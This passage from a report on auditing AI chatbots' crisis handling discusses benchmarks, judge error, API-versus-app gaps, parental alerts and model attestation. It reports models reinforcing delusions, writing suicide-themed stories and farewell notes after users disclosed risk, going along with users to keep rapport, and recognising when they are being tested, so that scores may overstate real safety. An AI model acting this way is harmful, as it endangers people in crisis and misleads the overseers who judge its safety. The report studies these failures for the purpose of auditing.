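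The simulated user and the chatbot then exchange messages, for up to 30 turns in VERA-MH. By default, models don't write much like people in crisis. Early simulated users wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues instructed them to match the language of their profile and to leave if the chatbot had nothing more to offer, and many now leave in apparent frustration.

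It is hard to check whether a simulated user is realistic. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), a test with 200 simulated patients, compared the patients' messages with 1,151 messages from real people who had talked to a voice chatbot about their mental health. The two sets overlapped substantially. But the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison covered only patients without risk and can't show whether the suicidal patients were realistic.

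After the conversation ends, a judge model scores the transcript. A single judge may be unusually lenient, so Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had three models vote on each criterion in *DistressBench*. They tested all 455 possible three-model panels from a pool of 15 and kept the one that agreed best with clinicians, although its lead over the runner-up was too small to be meaningful.

Finally, people check the panel of models that judges the chatbot's replies. Three clinicians separately marked 2,908 criteria as met or not met for Rein and colleagues. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.64, while the panel agreed with each clinician at 0.73 on average. The panel was therefore about as consistent with the clinicians as could be expected, but unclear instructions still limited its judgments. The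 clinicians disagreed most often about whether a reply had recognised the user's distress. The guidelines didn't specify whether the chatbot had to name the distress or could simply act on it.

When Rein and colleagues asked the same clinicians to rate the safety of each reply in a conversation, agreement fell to about 0.03. The researchers dropped the measure, so they make no claim about the point at which a conversation goes wrong. Auditors should be wary of a finding such as "the model became unsafe at turn 12" unless the evaluator can show that clinicians agree on what an unsafe turn is.

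### Transluce's evaluation

For its crisis study, Transluce used 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult edge cases, to test models released between May 2024 and July 2026. It ran each of the 77 model variants through roughly 650 conversations of about 20 messages.

More than 30 clinical experts, from organisations including the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped define and validate the 14 behaviours. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. Transluce identified the other seven during the project and calls them exploratory, so a high rate of one of these is weaker evidence that users would be harmed.

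The anonymised usage patterns from OpenAI and Anthropic could help Transluce correct its simulated users' style and topics. They are less useful for simulating how a user reacts to a bad reply, because a summary of many chats doesn't show how one person's mood changed during a conversation.

In Transluce's simulated conversations, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania about 2% to 36% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for the older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped users reach human support much more often. Transluce could test the older models only through the API, so people who used them in the apps may have had different safeguards. The improvement is large, but a buyer can't assume that every recent model is adequate, since the highest rate among them was still about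 36%.

Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. A user might reveal suicidal thoughts and later ask for help with a short story whose main character has the same job, family and plan. Recent models would often still write it. The few remaining cases where a model gave practical help with preparing for death also tended to follow this pattern, such as when a user wanted help with farewell notes to loved ones.

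Axios reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply a requested farewell note anyway. Older models were more likely to supply the material without expressing concern. A judge that checked only whether the reply mentioned a crisis line would pass a reply that does both, so a rubric needs separate criteria for the support the chatbot offered and the material it provided.

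A model that refused to write any fiction about suicide would fail the many writers who are in no danger. Evaluators can test whether a model distinguishes these writers from users in crisis by making the same request twice, once after the user has shown signs of distress and once after an ordinary conversation. If the model writes the same story both times, it is ignoring the signs of distress.

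### How other tests compare

Other tests come from companies with closer ties to AI developers. *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) introduces tests from mpathic, a clinician-founded company that works directly with leading AI labs. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news item, reports that OpenAI's own MentalHealthBench contains 1,215 synthetic conversations and 5,262 weighted criteria, and supports 19 languages.

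| Test | Maker | User's side of the conversation | Size | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce's evaluation | Transluce, a non-profit | Simulated users who react to the chatbot | 157 users, 77 model variants | Rate of each of 14 behaviours |
| VERA-MH | Spring Health, a mental health company | Simulated users who react | 100 users, ideally two conversations each | Five dimensions, rated by potential for harm |
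| DistressBench | Scale AI, a data company | Fixed messages written by clinicians and crisis counsellors | 718 conversations, 25 models | Share of weighted criteria that the last reply meets |
| mpathic's suicide benchmark | mpathic | Role plays designed by 50 clinicians | 300 role plays of 10–15 turns | Safety and helpfulness |
| MentalHealthBench | OpenAI | Synthetic conversations | 1,215 conversations | Weighted criteria developed with over 80 experts |

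Fixed messages make comparisons between models fair because every model answers the same words, but the user can't react to the replies. In DistressBench, the user's second message is the same whether the model's first reply was kind or dismissive. Rein and colleagues checked a sample of 18 conversations with four models and found that at least 90% of the transitions from the model's reply to the user's next message were still plausible.

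Simulated users who react to the model's replies avoid this problem but introduce another. A warm chatbot may prompt a simulated user to disclose something they wouldn't tell a cold one, and it must then respond to that disclosure, so the better model could face a harder test.

The tests also differ in length. Nearly all the multi-turn conversations in DistressBench have only three user messages, too few to show how a model responds as a crisis builds. Rein and colleagues had human testers hold 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one Gemini model, and 18 contained at least one violation. In the most common violation, the model went along with the user to keep rapport. The testers were trying to make the model fail, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary long conversations, but it suggests that short tests miss some failures.

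mpathic's results also depended on how openly the simulated user expressed the problem. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models handled explicit suicide risk better than murkier cases. They did less well on a separate test about eating disorders, in which users presented the disorder as dieting, discipline or fitness.

### What the 35% in DistressBench means

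In 35.3% of the DistressBench conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step the clinician had specified for getting help. The summary of Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, says that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". This wording could easily mislead readers, because the 35.3% counts conversations with any missed step and does not mean that a third of these users got no referral.

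The missing step might have been a particular crisis service or a safety measure suited to the situation. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the failed conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, while 5.5% offered none. If that sample is typical, about 2% of the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis contained no route to human help (5.5% of the 35.3% that failed).

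The scoring rule accounts for part of the gap because the judges look only at the last reply. In 21% of the multi-turn failures in the sample, the chatbot left a route to help out of its last reply but had mentioned it earlier, where the user could still find it. In 8% of the sample, the chatbot offered nothing adequate to the risk the user had expressed, and a general suggestion to "talk to someone" may be little use to a person in immediate danger. These shares are approximate because a language model did most of the sorting and one of the researchers checked 20 of the 200 cases.

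Other evidence suggests that referral is a weak point. Rein and colleagues cite a study that applied VERA-MH to ten general-purpose models, none of which scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding the user to human care.

The models' standard for good support may differ from that of the clinicians who wrote the criteria. Rein and colleagues showed each model one of its own replies that had failed a criterion, next to a reply that met it, and asked which was the better message to send. They then showed the model the criterion and asked which reply satisfied it. In 85% of the failures, by weight, the model correctly identified the reply that met the criterion but had not chosen it as the better message. When the failure was leaving out resources, 39% of the models' explanations included an argument that the omission was right. The experiment can't show which standard is right, but it gives auditors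 a reason to ask developers what standard they train their models to meet.

### Why the rankings differ

The top-ranked model differs from test to test. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 leads DistressBench with 88.4% of the weighted criteria, against a median of 71.4%. On K-Bench, Vowels and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the highest overall score and Claude Fable 5 the highest score for handling risk. Axios reports that in mpathic's suicide test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest across safety and helpfulness, while GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful responses.

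Some of the disagreement has a simple cause: the evaluators tested different models. Neither Sonnet 4.5 nor GPT-5.2 was among the 25 in DistressBench.

Missing replies can also affect a model's ranking. Claude Fable 5 came only 16th in DistressBench, partly because the API returned no text in 7.5% of its attempts, and Rein and colleagues score an empty response as zero. If they had counted only actual replies, its score would have risen from 69.4% to 75.3%, about level with the model in seventh place. The API returned no text in 34.2% of attempts in which the user was becoming agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell which layer of the service was filtering out the replies, and people who use the model through its app may never encounter this filter.

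The two benchmarks also reward different behaviours. K-Bench's risk score rewards a model for asking about the danger, and the models it tested differed most on this. DistressBench has no separate dimension for such questions. It gives credit for steps that calm the user and for a disclaimer that the chatbot isn't a clinician, among other things. The median model met only 8.3% of the disclaimer criteria, which appear in nearly every rubric because the prompt that Rein and colleagues used to draft the rubrics listed disclaimers as a standard heading. Dropping the disclaimer criteria would not change the order of the models.

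Reply length also affects the ranking. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply is 747 words, compared with a median of 320 across the models, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. Adjusting for length would move the model from first to seventh. That probably overcorrects, since including a crisis line and a safety plan makes a reply longer, but the rubric doesn't test whether someone in acute distress would read 747 words.

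Many differences between ranks are also too small to matter. In DistressBench, only 11 of the 24 gaps between neighbouring models are statistically reliable, and the leading K-Bench scores are 0.01 points apart. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models on a much wider range of behaviours and found that the order changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weights.

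A school authority choosing a chatbot should therefore look at results for the behaviours it cares about, with users the same age as its students, and ignore small differences in overall rank. An auditor checking OpenAI's 65% figure doesn't need a ranking, because that claim compares two versions of one product.

### When a developer writes the benchmark

A developer has some advantages in writing a test, because it knows how people use its product and can afford to hire many clinicians. OpenAI argues that most existing tests concentrate on emergencies, and it designed MentalHealthBench to also cover everyday conversations, such as those about stress or a difficult relationship.

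The overall score on a broad test can hide the failures an auditor is looking for. If emergencies made up a tenth of the test, a model could score 20 points lower on them and lose only two points overall. An auditor should ask for the emergency results separately.

OpenAI defines what counts as a good reply both for the benchmark and when training its models. Even if the company acts fairly, a high score may therefore show that the model has learned OpenAI's standard, but not that the standard is right. A developer can also release a benchmark together with a new model that scores highest on it. Belli and colleagues warn that this can be a way to advertise the model, which may have been exposed to the test during training.

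Opening the test to everyone removes the developer's private advantage but lets any company train on it. To limit this, Belli and colleagues generate new conversations for every run, though a developer could still tune a model to their 100 published profiles. Rein and colleagues keep half their conversations private, and Vowels and colleagues keep all their operational test materials secret, so outsiders have to trust them more.

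Outside researchers can also reuse a developer's test. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) describes how a team worked with clinicians to select 610 conversations about mental health from HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI benchmark that developers cite in their own model reports. The team scored 20 models with judges from three companies and found the leading models statistically tied. An auditor could do the same with MentalHealthBench by having independent clinicians pick out the emergencies and review the criteria.

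Evaluators who aren't AI developers may also have a stake in the results. Meta's models took the top three places in DistressBench, and Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025. Rein and colleagues found no sign that the judges favoured Meta. When they rescored the replies with three other judges, none of them Meta's, the top five stayed in the same order. Another Meta model, Llama 4 Maverick, came last. These checks suggest that the judges weren't biased towards Meta, but they can't show whether a model's training had prepared it for this kind of rubric.

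### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge that is nearly always right can still give a badly wrong failure rate when failures are rare. To correct the rate, an auditor needs the judge's sensitivity (the share of faulty conversations it flags) and specificity (the share of sound conversations it passes), both taken from the clinicians' checks.

The judge's flags are a mixture of real faults and false alarms:

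flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In an example with invented numbers, a judge flags 6% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The corrected rate of faulty conversations is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.87, or about 3.4%. Out of 1,000 conversations, roughly 34 are faulty, and the judge catches 31 of them. It also flags 29 of the 966 sound ones, so nearly half its flags are false alarms.

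The corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. It would be 5.6% if the specificity were 0.99 and 1.2% if it were 0.95. Suppose the 0.97 came from a check in which the judge passed 194 of 200 sound conversations. The 95% confidence interval for the specificity would then run from about 0.94 to 0.99, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 5%. The auditor would need clinicians to check many more sound conversations before reporting 3.4% with any confidence.

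The correction can also change how two models compare. If the same judge flagged 9% of another model's conversations, that model's raw rate would be 1.5 times the first model's, but its corrected rate would be twice as high (6.9% compared with 3.4%). This assumes that the judge makes the same errors with both models, which an auditor should check by having clinicians review conversations from each.

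A judge's overall agreement rate is no substitute for its sensitivity and specificity. If 3% of conversations contain a fault, a judge that never flags anything is right 97% of the time. The K-Bench judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items overall and on all the items about clinical judgement. But models averaged 99.8 out of 100 on clinical judgement, so there may have been very few failures to detect.

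### When a test finds no failures

A test that finds no failures can't show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent conversations and finds no dangerous reply. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. So at 95% confidence, the evaluator can say only that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, dividing three by the number of conversations gives the approximate upper limit.

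This calculation assumes that the conversations are independent. Evaluators usually run the same profiles several times, and a model that responds well to a simulated user once will probably do so again. If the 300 conversations came from 30 profiles run ten times each, and the result depended entirely on the profile, the evaluator would have only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit would rise from 1% to about 9.5%. In practice, the limit would fall somewhere between the two.

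In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in all three runs of 46 conversations, always at the same points. Rein and colleagues could tell from the repeated runs that the fault was consistent, but not how many other conversations might trigger it.

Transluce's roughly 650 conversations per variant came from 157 simulated users. If one variant never showed a certain fault, the upper limit on that fault's rate would be about 0.5% if the conversations were independent, but about 1.9% if each user counted as a single observation. An auditor who wants to rule out rare failures should therefore pay for more simulated users before more conversations with the same ones.

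### Why a simulated rate doesn't apply to real users

Multiplying these rates by the number of people in crisis would not give a meaningful estimate of how many people have their delusions or mania reinforced by a chatbot. For example, OpenAI's estimate implies that about 560,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in October 2025. Multiplying that number by 36%, the top of Transluce's range, would give a meaningless figure of some 200,000 people a week.

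A model's failure rate in a test with simulated users can be much higher than its rate with real users, mainly because evaluators choose simulated users to expose faults, not to match the real mix of users. Suppose half the simulated users are edge cases, which the model mishandles 20% of the time, and half are straightforward cases, which it mishandles 1% of the time. The model would fail in 10.5% of the test conversations. If edge cases made up only 2% of real crisis conversations, it would fail in about 1.4% of those. The test rate would be more than seven times the real rate, even if the evaluators made no mistakes.

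The test could also understate the risk to real users. A real user may return to the same chatbot every night for months, while a typical conversation in Transluce's test lasted about 20 messages. The test also counts conversations rather than people, and someone who has ten conversations a week has ten chances to encounter a fault.

If a company revealed how common each kind of conversation was, an auditor could reweight the simulated results to better match the real mix of users. The auditor would still have to assume that the model replies to real people as it does to simulated ones.

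Simulated users are much better suited to comparing models. Transluce used the same profiles for old and new models, so the fall from 69–82% to 2–36% is strong evidence that newer models reinforce delusions and mania less often in conversations of this type.

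## Testing the product people use and keeping the result current

Most crisis tests send simulated conversations to a model through the API, but people in crisis use an app, where what they see depends on more than the model.

### What the app adds to the model

Besides the filters and the switching between models described earlier, the app has standing instructions that set the model's tone and how it treats certain topics. Memory carries details over from earlier chats, so a reply can depend on what someone wrote days before. Age settings add restrictions for teenagers. Crisis banners and parental alerts are separate from the reply, so a tester who collects only the model's text will miss them.

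These layers can change the answer to a simple question. In 2024 Proof News, an investigative news outlet, asked Claude whether climate change was a hoax. Through the API, Claude declined to answer and referred to "reasonable arguments on multiple sides", but in the consumer app it emphatically rejected the idea. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites research on personalisation by Wang and colleagues, who found that the same prompts could produce different answers in real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions than in API calls with no stored history.

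The app can also introduce faults that an API test would not show. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, describes a test user who had gone four days without sleep and was hearing voices. During the conversation, ChatGPT prompted the user to choose between two versions of a reply to help evaluate a new release.

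### Whether the app is safer than the API

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half in ChatGPT. A model simulated users with delusions, mania or conspiracy theories, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API versions existed to let people evaluate the models used in ChatGPT.

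Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and that it referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app. With GPT-5 the gap was much smaller, and behaviour was slightly worse in the app. An auditor therefore can't correct an API score by assuming the app is always safer. The study was small and its two human graders agreed only moderately, but the main results held whichever grader was used.

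It is also hard to tell what causes a gap between API and app results. When the Media Ecosystem Observatory tried to extract harmful content from ChatGPT, it succeeded in 62% of attempts through the API and 38% in the app. But the API test used GPT-5.3-chat, while the app mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the flagship GPT-5.5. The difference could come from the app's safeguards, the change of model, or both. Google's Gemini produced harmful content at similar rates through the API (62%) and in the app (67%).

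Transluce was best placed to compare APIs with apps, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it privileged access to study the differences. It found that models were not generally safer in the app, apart from the resource banners. This is compatible with the results of Kirgis and colleagues, who found a large gap for GPT-4o, an older model. For a recent model, an API test is probably a reasonable guide to the text of its replies in the app.

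A sensible audit would run thousands of conversations through the API and repeat a sample in the app. The auditor needs about 200 conversations from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 20%. If each app conversation takes half an hour by hand, the app sample takes about 100 hours.

Some auditors test a copy of the app instead of the real one, building it by giving the same model similar instructions. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke warn against judging a copy on the aspects of a reply that the real product's guardrails are meant to change. Crisis handling is one of those aspects, so an auditor should test it in the real app.

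### The dispute over election answers

Companies sometimes dismiss a bad result by saying the evaluator tested the wrong product. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API. The non-profit said its results on the web interface were comparable.

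Companies had made the same argument two years earlier. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta and Google expected their consumer chatbots to reflect their work on voter information better than their APIs did. Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API version later.

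Anthropic's objection is fair, but the non-profit's web results weaken it considerably. To settle the matter, someone would have to ask the same questions on the same day through both the API and the web version, and record whether web search was on, since a model without it may give the old address of a polling place that moved last week. Even if Anthropic is right, the API results matter to voters who use other companies' apps built on Claude. An auditor can avoid most of this argument by agreeing with the developer beforehand on which settings count as the product.

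### Testing each safeguard from end to end

A parental alert protects a teenager only if the software detects the danger, the company decides to act, the message arrives, and the parent can act on it. An auditor should test each of these steps, because success at one is weak evidence of success at the next.

| Step | How to test it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Send the same disclosure in direct, hinted and misspelt forms, with and without irrelevant details | Whether the filter flags it and whether a banner appears |
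| Crisis-line referral | Use accounts of different ages in each country, and arrange test calls with the crisis line | Whether the number is right, when it appears and whether someone answers |
| Human review | Have the company's management approve planted conversations without telling the reviewers | Time to review, the decision and the reason |
| Parental alert | Link teenagers' test accounts to accounts that a colleague watches | Time of disclosure, time of arrival and what the alert contains |

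Irrelevant details can affect whether a safety feature appears. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In one case, a fictional 27-year-old patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed its crisis banner, which links to the 988 line, in all 16 versions of that case. When the researchers added normal lab results, which did not change the danger, the banner appeared in none of the 16.

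The banner appeared in only four of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts. It was more likely to appear when the patient had not identified a method, even though identifying one indicates greater clinical risk. The study covers one point in time, and its prompts made ChatGPT Health choose one of four levels of urgency, which real users wouldn't ask it to do. Even so, adding one paragraph of blood test results to a case stopped the banner from appearing at all, so an auditor who tested only one version of that case would have recorded either a perfect score or a total failure.

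Scoring how well a model refers someone to help is harder than checking whether it shows a banner. Vals AI, an evaluation company, found that every model in one comparison recognised a teenager's explicit disclosure of suicidal thoughts. But *Child AI Safety* (Mock and Parham, 2026) reports that some of the models then gave only a vague referral, while others also assessed the immediate danger and helped the teenager reach a real person.

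Common Sense Media measured how often ChatGPT referred users to crisis resources before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of protections that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that appear to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Three psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource, and testers sent those prompts from 13-year-olds' accounts. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. On suicide and self-harm prompts it fell from 88% to 77%, and on depression prompts from 63% to 3%.

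Some of the other figures are less alarming. The share of replies offering a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six replies that could easily be chance. Common Sense Media counts the remaining 26% as missed referrals, but 94% of all replies told the teenager to involve a trusted adult, so at least three-quarters of the "missed" replies must have included that advice. An auditor should decide with clinicians, before scoring, which dangers call for more than that advice.

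The launch may not have caused the fall in hotline referrals either, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that the experts thought needed none.

### The parental alerts that never arrived

To test OpenAI's alerts to parents, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, registered them to teenagers and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played four characters: a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life, a 13-year-old who wanted to cut herself more deeply, and two who had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures. OpenAI aims to send alerts within an hour, but none of the parents' accounts received one.

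Four alerts did arrive during weeks of separate testing on other accounts. Before the launch, testers sent 541 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to warrant crisis resources and received two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first such disclosure. After the launch, they sent 251 such prompts and received two more alerts, both within an hour of testing on the topic. Neither of the later alerts included the time of the conversation.

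OpenAI replied that parent and teenage accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it updated a help page to explain this. Common Sense Media checked its accounts, found some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its interpretation.

OpenAI's reply explains some of the missing alerts, but not those from accounts that had been linked for longer. Even if there were only six of those accounts, the absence of alerts would let an auditor say with 95% confidence that the chance of an alert in this kind of conversation was below about 39%. A parent who had switched on the feature would expect a much higher chance. The three-hour wait is also a weakness if a parent links the accounts because a child is already in trouble.

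Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on an account's history of crisis conversations rather than on how serious a disclosure is. The evidence for this is weaker, because the accounts that produced alerts were paid and those that produced none were free, so the type of account could also explain the difference. Eating-disorder alerts also went live only on 10 September, so any earlier test of them was bound to fail.

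An auditor could separate these explanations by using the same disclosure throughout and varying one condition at a time. Three kinds of chat history (none, homework only, and earlier crises), two linking times and two account types would make 12 combinations. Ten accounts for each would make 120, and someone would have to watch them for at least a week to catch late alerts.

The auditor should also test which users get the protections. Common Sense Media's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then wrote about 1,000 prompts over seven days in the style of young teenagers, mentioning middle school and giving their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never turned on the teenage protections. The auditor should test memory separately. After describing signs of psychosis, one tester claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it, and ChatGPT removed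 the disclosures from its memory.

Smaller services can get better results. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* describes simulated crises in Sonar and Alongside, two apps that schools provide. With both apps, a real person called the test account's guardian and notified the school. This kind of response is much easier for a school service than for a product with a billion users.

Chakarian reported on 11 October, in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, that OpenAI has also released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Common Sense Media found no published safety data on individual features that would let a parent or evaluator check the claims made at launch. An auditor checking the alerts would want to know how many OpenAI sent, how long they took and how many of the flagged teenagers were in danger.

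### How many alerts would be right

A company could send more alerts by making its detector more sensitive, but most of the extra alerts might be wrong. Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 1,500 of them (0.15%) are in crisis, the share that OpenAI estimated for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% catches 1,350 of them and misses 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. About 12% of the 11,335 alerts are correct.

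That may be acceptable for a banner, which takes most people only a moment to read, but an alert to a parent can do lasting damage. One of Common Sense Media's characters lived with an abusive father and told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. Even a correct alert might have endangered her, so an auditor should check whether the company offers another adult to contact.

Raising the specificity to 99.9% would make about 57% of the alerts correct. Human reviewers could also help at the original specificity. If they confirmed 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones, they would pass on 1,215 correct alerts and about 499 wrong ones, so 71% would be correct. But the detector and reviewers together would now miss 285 of the 1,500 people in crisis. The calculation also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, which is optimistic because both read the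 same ambiguous text.

Reviewing 11,335 alerts for five minutes each would take about 27 full-time staff. A service with a billion weekly users would need 27,000.

The figures are much worse for threats of violence, which are rarer. If ten people in a million were planning an attack, the same detector would catch nine of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. A company that passed every alert to the police would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time, and a police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

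Human review can fail too. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The Media Ecosystem Observatory reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations in the months before. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some urged the company to tell the police, but its leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. Sam Altman later apologised, and OpenAI lowered the threshold.

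In that case the detector worked, but staff made the wrong decision when they chose not to report the account. An auditor should therefore ask for the written threshold for reporting and test it with planted cases just above and below it. The auditor should also review a random sample of the accounts that staff chose not to report, because one terrible outcome can't show how often the old threshold led to the right decision.

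Detectors of suicide risk can only use what people write, and MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) notes that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked. It also describes a check of 800 conversations that found three potentially high-risk ones, or 0.38%, that the system had missed. Because that percentage is a share of all the conversations, it doesn't show what fraction of the high-risk ones the system missed. If 30 of the 800 were high-risk, it missed one in ten.

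### How long a result stays valid

Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results with an August run of the same 14 opening prompts. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour through the API. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed, although the API version name was the same. Differences in how the two runs were set up might explain some of the reversal, but GPT-4o's results barely changed, which makes a change to GPT-5 more likely.

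The version was called "gpt-5-chat-latest". A name like that can refer to a different model from one week to the next, so an auditor should ask for a dated version that the company promises not to change. The app usually doesn't let users choose a dated version, so an auditor testing it can only record the date and time of every conversation.

Scores can also change because models get better at recognising tests. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 also often suspected it was being tested. If a newer model is better at spotting tests, some of its apparent improvement may not carry over to real users.

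Simulated users often make it easy for a model to detect that it is being tested. In one of the conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran, the simulated user claimed to call the 988 line, ride in an ambulance and arrive at a hospital, all while chatting with GPT-5. An auditor can write an obviously artificial version and a realistic version of each case, and give both to the old and new models. If the new model does better only on the artificial version, the auditor shouldn't report an improvement.

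The best protection against unannounced changes is to keep testing. Suppose a model fails in 5% of conversations when the auditor signs the report. The auditor then runs 200 test conversations a week and investigates whenever 17 or more fail. If the failure rate stays at 5%, this will cause a false alarm about once a year. If the rate doubles to 10%, the auditor has about an 80% chance of noticing in the first week. Smaller changes take longer to detect, and a rare but deadly fault might never show up in 200 conversations. Some of the test conversations should be new each week, in case the company has trained the model on the old ones.

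The report should also state when its findings expire. Findings from a crisis audit could reasonably expire when the company introduces a new model, changes the router, instructions or crisis filters, or extends the product to a new age group or country. A confirmed alarm from the weekly test should also end them. They should have a fixed expiry date too, perhaps six months away, because the auditor may never hear about the company's changes. The contract should require the company to report those changes within a few days.

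### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

An auditor who has tested one version needs a way to know that users are getting it. Three technical methods are available for this, and the resources they require differ greatly.

The cheapest way to check whether the public service runs the tested model is to compare their outputs statistically. The auditor sends the same prompts to both many times, then checks whether the two sets of replies could plausibly have come from the same source. For example, if one model answers "yes" to a prompt 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, about 100 replies from each would usually reveal the difference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a more general version of this test on companies that host Meta's Llama models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public. They found that the outputs of 11 of 31 services differed from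 those produced by the weights Meta had released.

This comparison works well through an API but is harder in the consumer app, whose instructions and memory change the replies even when the model is the same. A mismatch there doesn't prove that the company swapped the model. Matching replies aren't conclusive either, because two versions might answer ordinary prompts identically and differ only when someone mentions suicide. The auditor should therefore include crisis prompts.

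Secure-hardware attestation gives stronger evidence. A chip in the company's data centre calculates a fingerprint of the software and model weights that the machine has loaded, and signs it with a key built into the chip. The auditor compares the signed fingerprint with that of the tested model. This usually slows the model only slightly, but the company has to install and configure suitable hardware.

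The signature covers one machine at one time. The company could run the approved model on that machine and send most users to another machine, so the auditor also needs evidence of where users' requests go. The chip's protection can also fail. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys from leading processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which an AI company has if it runs its own data centres.

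With a cryptographic proof, the auditor doesn't have to trust the hardware. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which commits it to one set of weights without revealing them. For each reply the auditor wants to check, the company produces a proof that those weights generated it. The auditor can verify the proof quickly, but producing it takes a lot of computing power. Prototypes published by 2025 needed minutes to prove a single pass through a model much smaller than those behind ChatGPT. Companies can't do this for every conversation, so for now the method suits occasional checks of small models.

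For most crisis audits, statistical comparison and a contractual duty to report changes are enough, and attestation is worth the effort only if the auditor suspects deception. None of these methods covers the crisis banner or the parental alert unless the company includes that software in the attestation. The auditor should keep testing both features from the user's side, for example by sending a disclosure from a linked account each month. Using a new account each time, linked well in advance, would keep earlier disclosures from affecting the result.

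## What a report on crisis handling should disclose

Most people who rely on an audit, such as parents and school authorities, will see only the report and never the test conversations. A failure rate of 4% means little to them unless they know what counted as a failure, which version of the app the auditor tested and what the company refused to show the auditor.

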